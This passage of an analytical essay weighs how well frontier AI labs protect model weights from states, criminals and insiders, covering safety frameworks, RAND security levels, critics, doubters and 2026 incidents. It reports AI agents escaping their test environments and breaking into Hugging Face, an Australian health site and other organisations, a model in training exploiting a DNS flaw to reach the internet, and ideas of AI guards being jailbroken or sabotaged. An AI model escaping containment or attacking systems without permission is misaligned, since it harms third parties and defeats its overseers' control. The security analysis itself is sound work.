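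Given how Google DeepMind describes the danger, it is hard to see why its recommendation stops at SL4. Brass wanted SL5 at a similar stage, and a state might plausibly mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that could cause a catastrophe in a thief's hands. Google DeepMind says that its recommendations are minimum levels and that its actual security may commonly exceed them, but it gives no indication in the framework of when it would go beyond SL4.

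Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the measures RAND lists. This is a fair use of the scale, since RAND warned that its lists were not a complete standard, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's security against a fixed list. The levels are also recommendations, and Google DeepMind can proceed with less security than they call for if it judges its security adequate by other criteria, such as how well other labs protect similar models. The outside analysis found little accountability to anyone beyond the company.

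### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to the High and Critical capability categories. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Distinguishing development from deployment makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief can steal a model before its developer releases it.

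OpenAI's 2025 framework described its High security standard in broad themes. It did not specify which attackers the standard should stop, and the critics based their estimate of SL2 or slightly better on this vague wording. OpenAI promised to publish summaries of the results of internal and independent security audits. It left the Critical security standard for a later version.

OpenAI set a very high Critical threshold for AI research. A model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example was a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. The 2025 reviewer's condition for SL5 corresponded to about a threefold speed-up in overall progress, so a model could meet it without reaching OpenAI's fivefold measure.

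Cybersecurity was the first field to reach the Critical category. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met this threshold. In one test, the model found flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

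OpenAI described two dangers it had to address before releasing Astra: malicious customers might use the model for attacks, or the model might attack something without permission. OpenAI did not include the theft of Astra's weights by a state, although a foreign intelligence service would obviously want such a model. The company had mentioned stronger weight protection and encryption on 7 August, but did not say whom these measures should keep out.

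Labs that agree to match security to risk can still disagree about how much security a particular model needs, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI do over cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind does not think security beyond SL2+ is justified for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, because the added security would hinder innovation. OpenAI requires its strictest controls for research involving Astra. The two companies define their thresholds differently and OpenAI does not use RAND's scale, so it is unclear whose weights would be safer.

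According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed written safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to make such practices official. OpenAI had thus declared a model Critical before it finished rewriting the rules for models at that level.

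OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### Meta, xAI and the comparison between labs

Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, counted both among nine developers whose policies included capability thresholds. METR found that xAI relied more heavily than most on numerical test scores. A score gives a clear trigger, but it can miss a dangerous ability that the test does not measure. Meta shared its early Llama model widely, and securing a model's weights matters only while the company keeps them private.

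The table compares what the other three labs have said about the attackers they aim to stop and about outside checks.

| Lab and policy | Trigger | Attacker named | Level claimed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help with mass-casualty weapons for people with basic training | Most non-state groups and untargeted state attacks | ASL-3 | Planned tests by outside security specialists |
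| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatic acceleration of AI development | State-level adversaries | ASL-4, with details to follow | None specified for the future standard |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Automation of top research teams | None specific to this stage | Roadmap goals, without a guaranteed result | Possible outside review of its risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe weapons, cyber or manipulation risk | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | SL2+ | At the company's discretion |
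| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | AI progress substantially faster than before | Crime syndicates and insiders, through RAND's scale | SL3 | At the company's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Full automation of any Google AI research team | Standard state operations, through RAND's scale | SL4 | At the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability | None | High standard, with no RAND level | Public summaries of audits promised |
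| OpenAI, August 2026 | Critical cyber capability | None for weight theft | Strictest internal controls, with no RAND level | Evaluators who study alignment and monitoring |

The outside checks are improving, but they focus on how models behave. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The first report, published in February 2026, has a section on security controls. A reviewer could examine the company's claims about those controls, but that would not test whether a skilled attacker could steal the model's weights.

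In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models and internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These projects could reveal weaknesses in how OpenAI controls its models, but none tests its defences against a foreign intelligence service.

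### Spending, staff and paused work

The labs can cite spending on security, but many of their announcements don't say which attackers the work is meant to stop. Anthropic was the most specific in 2025. In May, it reported that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, and its policy lists the attackers they are meant to stop. In October 2024, it had described the controls it planned to use, many of which were already in place. Several employees would have to approve access to weights, and access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders, search its offices for listening devices and allow only approved software on staff computers.

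In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI made a corresponding announcement outlining stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. It later cited this as evidence that its framework worked. OpenAI's account describes its effort but does not specify a class of attacker against which that effort could be judged.

Security restrictions disrupted research much more visibly in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work quickly, but reviewed each type of task first. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

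OpenAI also paused work on Astra in August. On 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting for more secure systems, and the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not publish a total cost, but delaying its most important models is expensive for a company competing to release them.

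In September, OpenAI stopped work again after a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the outside world. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described research systems that cut frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI also tested these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

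OpenAI built these defences mainly to contain its own models, so they aren't a claim that it can stop a state, but they should still make theft harder. A network that prevents a model from sending data to the internet also blocks one route for a human thief, and a hijacked employee account is less useful if it has fewer permanent privileges. But these measures may do little against a bribed technician or a spy at a chip supplier. A lab has to deal with all of those routes to reach SL5 on RAND's scale.

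In August 2026, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is a large commitment compared with the two part-time members of its security team in 2022. However, reliability and privacy are partly separate from protecting weights, and outsiders cannot tell from a headcount which attackers the engineers are supposed to stop.

Anthropic's experimental "moonshot" projects are more directly relevant to attacks by top states. In *Previous goals* (2026), the company says it pursued them because it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. One project produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker could not secretly substitute or alter a model. The other tested what research would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks.

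In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the isolation project from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on broader security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built small isolated environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had given little attention to the matching physical security. It planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon.

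## The doubters' case that the demand is too strict or misdirected

Some outsiders have stronger doubts about SL5 as a whole than Anthropic has about isolated networks. They agree with the critics that the labs have weak defences, but not that every lab must be able to stop a leading state before it builds AGI. Some think no lab could do it. Others would protect less, expect AI to make the job easier, or think a thief would gain little. Some also worry that strict secrecy would keep the public from learning what the labs are doing.

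### Protecting the weights and little else

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage used the half-joking name "security doomers" for people who think AI systems can't be protected from capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considered their position reasonable and granted most of the facts behind it, but rejected it.

Brundage's main concern was that strict security would slow labs down. Employees already complain about using a company phone, and would object much more to leaving their electronics outside the office. If a lab splits its research into compartments, fewer people can think about each problem. American labs can't require everyone to hold a security clearance, because they depend on many foreign citizens. He thought that no lab was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept measures that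 halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. Labs also have weak incentives to prevent theft, because if the public never learns of one, the company may suffer no consequences while its users and its country bear the harm.

In response, Brundage proposed a narrower goal of very strong security for some models, mainly for their weights. Because few people need the weights file itself, a lab could keep it in a data centre that accepts only certain kinds of request, limits the traffic on its cables and requires several people to approve any transfer. The lab could apply stricter rules to its most sensitive models than to the rest.

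He gave two examples of security that has worked. Governments have kept nuclear weapons ready for use without letting terrorists get them. Companies have protected root keys, the secret numbers on which much of the internet's encryption depends, even though billions of people rely on them. Root keys are the closer comparison, since the public benefits from them without ever handling them. But a frontier model has far more points of attack, because it has to run on many chips and answer requests nobody can predict, while a key is a short number that can stay inside one sealed device.

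Brundage also expected the cost to fall if labs shared it. He wanted governments and philanthropists to support two projects in particular. One was confidential computing, which could not yet handle production-size models and needed more testing against serious attackers. The other was a set of public software designs that would let a lab's staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

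He wanted stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, but he didn't demand perfect security. This is a useful test, but it becomes harder to pass as models become more expensive to train. A state with enough chips and skilled engineers has little financial reason to spend $1 billion stealing a model that it could train for $100 million. If training costs $5 billion, the same theft would save it $4 billion.

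The critics' best reply concerns algorithmic secrets. Brundage suspected that protecting most of them would be too costly, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. He was somewhat reassured that a thief needs chips to use the idea, since governments can control chips more easily. But the states that worry the critics most have large computing industries. If Aschenbrenner is right that the methods for building AGI are the first thing to protect, such a state could steal them and train its own model, however well the lab guarded its weights.

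### Assuming that the weights will be stolen

The LessWrong commenter jbash, the former security professional who rejected the request for an 80 to 90 per cent chance of protecting weights for two years, thought even the narrower goal was out of reach. In the discussion under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, jbash argued that RAND's measures left out many standard spying techniques, but didn't list any. Formal security levels also tend to treat security as enforcing a policy. Even perfect enforcement would fail if the policy overlooked something, and jbash doubted that anyone could write a perfect policy.

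The commenter also argued from experience with clients, who would ask for a high level of assurance and then refuse to do what it required. They usually adopted something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent. jbash expected labs to do the same with isolated networks and saw an early sign in RAND's wording, which allows a "completely isolated network" to have strictly limited outside connections.

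Past espionage gives this pessimism some support. Situational Awareness, which argues for locking down the labs, cites the penetration of a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and dozens of zero-days a year that take an average of seven years to detect. But known cases can't establish the odds of a successful theft, because spies hide their successes and defenders rarely announce the attacks they have stopped.

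Two years may also be longer than a lab needs. If a state has an even chance of stealing the weights within two years, and the risk is constant, its chance of succeeding in any given six months is about 16 per cent. Security that fails jbash's test could therefore still protect a lab through a short dangerous period. The risk is higher if spies are already inside when that period begins. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for over a year, so a lab can't neglect security until the last moment and then rely on these odds.

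When another reader asked for a better strategy, jbash had no good answer but leaned towards reducing the harm after a theft. jbash thought the security that labs needed, if it was possible at all, would "basically shut them down" and leave the lead to whichever company did without it. But jbash was not hopeful about reducing the harm either, because a lab would have to admit that its defences were likely to fail before it would plan for a theft.

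*Dan Braun's Shortform* applied Hobbhahn's point about stolen models to AI control, a field that looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers. A thief would not be bound by the lab's controls, so a plan that assumes theft has to rely on measures that work outside the lab, such as limiting the thief's supply of chips or reaching an agreement with the thief's government. The lab's defences would still be useful under such a plan, since they could delay a state and keep out weaker thieves.

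### Letting AI do the security work

Some critics expected AI to speed up part of the security work. Shlegeris (2024), in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, saw a larger role for it, because a lab that needs to protect AGI would by then have very capable AI to help. He was thinking mainly of security rules that a company could enforce if it had almost unlimited, trustworthy staff, rather than of AI that finds and fixes software flaws.

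He concentrated on insiders, because most outside attackers begin by taking over an insider's account, and described four ways in which AI could help:

- **Monitoring.** An AI system reads each command an employee types. It blocks the most suspicious ones and alerts a colleague, and marks doubtful ones for later review.
- **Trust displacement.** Employees lose the power to run sensitive commands themselves. They describe in plain English what they need, and an AI system does it. This makes it harder to hide an attack in a carefully written command.
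- **Fine-grained permissions.** AI works out exactly which files and functions each program needs and blocks the rest. Tools for this already exist, but few companies outside the military use the strictest ones because they are so tedious to configure.
- **Investigation.** AI looks into every automatic warning, including the many that human staff have no time to examine.

An insider might try to trick the AI system with a jailbreak, a message written to make a model ignore its instructions. Shlegeris thought the defence could survive this even if jailbreaks remained possible. A spy can't keep trying at work if the first failure leads to dismissal. But the spy could practise on public models at home, or have a government do so. For some tasks, the lab could also keep any text the suspect wrote away from the AI investigator.

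Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether all this would radically reduce the overall risk. In 2024 he said labs weren't planning such measures. That has started to change, as Anthropic now plans to have AI search its development records. Monitoring is also more expensive than the idea of unlimited AI labour suggests, as OpenAI's costs show.

Readers of the post found problems that more computing power won't solve. One with practical security experience said AI can only examine activity that a company records, and that collecting the right records is a huge investment. An employee who knows that one command program is monitored can use another. Good permission management also means finding ways for people to do their jobs with less access, which they tend to resist. The reader thought AI could not change a company's culture in this way, especially at labs whose staff might leave for a competitor.

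Another reader feared that the AI guards would become the best target. An attacker who controlled them could erase logs, forge evidence and have an employee who noticed the intrusion dismissed as a leaker. A lab can test whether a new model is more capable than the last, but it may not discover a hole in its AI-designed security until somebody exploits it. Shlegeris had set aside the possibility that the models would sabotage the defences and said that it would need further precautions. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that a lab can't assume its models will cooperate.

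Attackers will have capable AI too. Schneier observed in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that a model needs the same knowledge to repair a software flaw as to exploit it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes in *Open-weight models* an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users of the browser had not yet received. From these, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. This weakens the hope that AI will make software secure, but it matters less for Shlegeris's argument, because a lab can watch its staff and restrict their permissions in ways that an attacker can't copy.

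His proposals do not address a large part of SL5. All four deal with what people do on computers, so they would not stop a spy from picking up signals through an unshielded wall or tampering with a chip before delivery. AI might help engineers design a better building or chip, but someone still has to make it. If AI does the software work in months, the physical work will determine when the lab is ready. The best reply to Shlegeris is therefore the 2025 reviewer's advice to start with the work that AI will not speed up.

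### How much a thief would gain

Doubters also question whether stolen weights are worth so much trouble. A rival can legally download an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights to the public. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag is only four months, stealing a closed model's weights seems to save a rival very little time.

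The doubters' argument is strongest for criminals and terrorists, who can't train a frontier model themselves. If they can download something equally dangerous a few months later, an expensive effort to guard the original delays them only by those months. The delay is still useful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander put closed models' lead at about six months and argued that they could be used in that time to warn people of a danger and help them prepare. He also expected governments to ban open-weight models after the first serious AI-assisted attacks. If they did, terrorists could no longer count on a free replacement, and guarding the original weights would matter more.

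Four months may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The delay was four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers had trained their models on the public questions. The figure for private tests could be somewhat too high, since testers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would especially interest an intelligence service.

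These comparisons also leave out models that labs have not announced. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of a forecasting group, guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Adding Epoch AI's four months, a thief who stole a lab's newest internal model could gain seven to thirteen months over someone who waited for an open equivalent. A state's advantage would be smaller if its own companies were also holding back better models.

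The critics' main reply is that a lead of a few months will matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose automation triples the leading lab's rate of progress, in line with the 2025 reviewer's estimate. A rival four months behind reaches the same stage four months later, and by then the leading lab has made what used to be a year's progress. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points would have grown to about 24, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

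If the rival then speeds up just as much, it remains four months behind, but those months now contain three times as much progress. If the rival has fewer chips, it falls further behind in time as well. Stealing the first automated researcher would let it avoid much of this loss. The small lead of 2026 is therefore a good argument against spending heavily to protect an ordinary chatbot, but not against protecting a model that can automate research. The reply depends on AI tripling the pace of progress, which no one has yet demonstrated.

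### What secrecy would hide

Strict security could also make the labs harder for outsiders to watch. Kokotajlo expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for months, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this small group would most likely believe the system was safe when it was in fact misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Even if the system was safe, the people who controlled it might use it to seize power.

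Kokotajlo's historical example was the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress, which might have cut its funding, but not from Soviet spies. He likewise expected the Chinese government to find out much of what was happening with AGI while the American public did not. Some security measures would make this worse. The AI monitoring that Shlegeris proposed to catch spies could also catch an employee trying to warn the public.

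Kokotajlo still wanted labs to keep their weights from terrorists. He proposed that they publish the abilities of their internal models and a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public. He also proposed that they let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models under heavy monitoring. He accepted that some hostile people would learn things sooner as a result.

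The critics can accept most of this, because a lab can publish test results without giving anyone a copy of the model. Outside access is harder to combine with SL5. Ten thousand users would need some connection to a system that RAND wants completely isolated, and any of them could collect the model's answers to train a copy. A detailed safety case might also reveal algorithmic secrets. A lab could reduce these risks by admitting a few inspectors to a secure site, much as OpenAI has promised deep access to four organisations. But then far fewer people would be working on the problem than Kokotajlo wanted.

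Strict security could also cause problems between governments by hiding their AI projects from one another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examined a world in which states hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. For this to work, the projects must be secure enough to keep weights from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and attack them if necessary. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, so a lab that reached SL5 would undermine the arrangement. Barnett and Scher did not recommend this arrangement because they doubted its stability and thought its risk of war was high. They preferred an international system for halting dangerous AI work.

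A critic could answer that governments can learn about one another's progress without leaving weights exposed, for example through agreed inspections. Those inspections would have to be in place before security became strict. Otherwise each state would be guessing how far ahead the other was, and might speed up out of fear.

In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan also worried that secure weights encourage a race, arguing that if anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training one. So far, though, the risk of theft has not deterred the labs, which kept building more capable models while the critics believed that a leading state could steal them.

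## How secure the labs are now

The critics believe that a leading state could already steal a frontier model, and most of the doubters agree. Neither side relies on a published test in which skilled attackers tried to copy a lab's weights. Outsiders have had to judge the labs from what the companies write about themselves, where they run their models and, in 2026, a series of accidents.

### Outside assessments

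The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) gives the broadest assessment of lab security. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They reviewed existing research but did not inspect the labs. They concluded that security varies across the industry and may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

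These findings are more about what the labs promise than how well their defences work. Bengio and colleagues explained that outsiders had checked little of what companies do under their safety frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little and no standard external audit exists. They also cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

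In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written in about August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who keeps a public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, reviewed each company's security claims. Until May 2025, AI companies had said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each conceded that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. After that, they could call those models safe only if their safeguards worked, including those that keep extremists from stealing the weights.

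Stein-Perlman thought that these models needed SL3, because criminals who stole one might publish it. He worked from the companies' public statements, with these results:

| Company | What it claimed | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attackers, including organised crime and corporate espionage teams | Adequate if true, but the exception for insiders is dubious |
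| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2; names no attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Meets SL2 | Credible, but too weak for its current models |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated non-state thief | Very implausible |

He fully believed only the most modest claim. His doubt about Anthropic concerned the exception for insiders, which Greenblatt had also questioned. Outside attackers often begin by taking over an employee's account, so a lab that many of its employees could steal from is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

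He argued that few technology companies are as secure as xAI claimed to be, that even Google does not claim as much, and that xAI gave no justification for its claim. He also noted that, on the same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and its chatbot, Grok. The mistake suggests that xAI was careless with data, but it is little direct evidence about the security of the systems that hold its model weights.

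Other outsiders gave similar estimates. The former member of Anthropic's security team guessed in 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed about SL2. All these estimates come from informed people, but none is based on an inspection. They also predate the security changes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI made in 2026.

### Whether Anthropic's cloud partners could take its weights

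Anthropic's Claude models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that hosting the weights this way broke the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He published the argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement with Microsoft, and had sent Anthropic a version of it a month or two earlier.

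Habryka argued that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it should stop, and he saw no reason to exclude teams at the three cloud companies, which have more use for a rival's model than most firms. He said that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the team could get physical access to the machines that run Claude. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights fairly easily. He cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist such an attack, and said most of those measures were not yet standard.

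Habryka inferred where the weights were from the regions in which each cloud company offered Claude, without inspecting a data centre. He thought a theft of this kind was unlikely. He gave a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that the executives would face prison and that the damage to the company would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had taken a comparable risk when they cheated on emissions tests. He added that the policy promised to stop certain classes of attacker, whether or not they were likely to try.

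Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, without exception. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a private message that the policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. A colleague whom Habryka calls Holden also said that the change put the threat outside the policy's scope.

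Clinton first answered that the protections work at the cloud companies, but the later answers were that the policy includes no promise to stop some of the people there.

Habryka and Holden then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors, and said that the 5 to 15 people he had consulted agreed. Holden thought it naturally included people at other companies who had authorised access, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. RAND's 2024 report doesn't settle the matter. A commenter who searched it during the discussion found that it gave company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that there are other kinds, but rarely mentioned any. Habryka estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he had expected 50 to 100.

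Holden did not accept those numbers. He had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. But the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and Holden could not explain the wording, even after asking around. On his narrower reading, the promise covers a data-centre worker who can reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights. Holden's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka replied that his original charge then applied again, because he thought many such people could steal the weights.

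Another commenter defended the cloud companies, writing that Amazon's Nitro system gives employees, however senior, no way to read a customer's data. The commenter added that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections.

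NCC Group's review deserves some weight because it is the only independent test of a technical control that anyone in the debate cited. But it covered only one company's system, and Habryka was most worried about Microsoft, whose data centres he understood to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. The review also looked at what employees can do with the system as built, which doesn't establish what would happen if the company that built it tried to defeat its controls.

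Nobody in the exchange showed whether a partner's staff could extract the weights. Habryka was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading of the policy. Holden remained unconvinced but said he would push for clearer wording. Three months later Anthropic replaced the policy, which Habryka called "obviously unworkable" in a remark that Mowshowitz quoted.

An intelligence service would care very little about the definition of an insider, because a technician it had bribed could do the same damage whether he worked for Anthropic or Amazon. Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 would stop an insider working for a state. The practical weakness is that much of Anthropic's security against such people depends on companies it does not control, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word that those companies' defences are good enough.

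### What the lack of a known theft shows

According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The leaks of Llama and a Mistral model did not count as thefts because the leakers had received their copies with the developer's permission. Attackers had broken into other systems at AI companies, including Microsoft's email systems.

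A year later, the statement still appears true of the frontier labs, but it needs qualifying for the wider industry. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known group motivated by money. In the second, the intruders reached Fireworks' systems by attacking a cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines.

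Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says that in some cases the first attackers also reached partly built models. If the intruders copied these files, criminals have now stolen model weights. But Fireworks' main business is giving developers access to open models, so the files were probably customers' modified versions of models that anyone can download. Their theft would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic guards its best model. The second breach does support Habryka's point about suppliers, because the intruders came in through one.

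The Fireworks attackers also drew attention to themselves by running an unauthorised program on the company's machines, and Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. Inc. Russia reports that an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool whose maker was a Fireworks customer. A government that had copied a frontier model to use in secret would have good reason to avoid such visible acts.

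Copying a model's weights would leave the original file in place. The lab's model would keep working as before, and staff would discover the theft only if a system had logged the copying and someone had checked the log. The lab might keep the theft to itself or tell only the government. The public would therefore hear nothing if a careful thief had succeeded, just as it would if nobody had stolen anything.

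The lack of a publicly known theft is decent evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but very weak evidence that states have not, because the public would be less likely to hear of a theft by a state. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts by giving a 20 per cent chance that somebody stole a certain lab's weights in the past year. If the public would hear of such a theft 80 per cent of the time, a year without news should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If the public would hear of it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. Criminals who wanted to sell or publish a model would be closer to the first case, and an intelligence service would be closer to the second.

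Chinese hackers have targeted private AI research and models, both at AI labs and at organisations that use AI in fields such as healthcare and the military, according to Google research from September 2026 cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. The article also describes a group aligned with China that had sent deceptive emails to American AI policy specialists since at least April 2025. These reports show that Chinese hackers were trying to learn about American AI, but they don't show that the hackers got a frontier lab's weights. The best-documented copying by Chinese companies was done through distillation, which needs only a model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse them of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

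### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, the labs accidentally revealed more about their defences than any assessor had found. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, calling this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that OpenAI took weeks to bring the activity under control.

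At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Meta and Google later reported similar behaviour by their own agents. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

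Outsiders discovered some of the later incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, searches the internet for traces of unusual behaviour by AI agents. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, OpenAI confirmed after Transluce's discoveries that its agents had got into an Australian government health website. The agents had also tried and failed to get into the sites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

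These incidents are strong evidence that the labs' test environments were not properly sealed and that the labs were slow to notice. A human thief who had already got into the same systems might have found the same ways out. The incidents are weaker evidence about how well the labs protect model weights, which a lab may keep on separate and better-guarded machines. No published account describes an agent copying out its developer's weights. OpenAI has tightened its research systems since July, so the incidents don't show how well it could contain its models by December.

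These incidents are not evidence that a state has stolen anything, and none of the accounts connects the agents to a government. The labs had started the agents inside their own systems, and the agents attacked other organisations from there. To steal a model, a foreign intelligence service would first have to get into the lab, then find the weights and remove terabytes of data unnoticed.

The delays make the absence of a known theft less reassuring. In July, the victim of the attack was another company, which announced it before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. When a thief copies a lab's weights, the victim is the lab itself, and there may be no outsider to alert it.

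### What Congress asked

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led a group of House Democrats in asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the incidents. Their two letters, which also called for hearings, had 51 signatures (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Both companies sent some information, but Casar said on 2 September that neither had been as open as the letters demanded (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Later that month, senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions about Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

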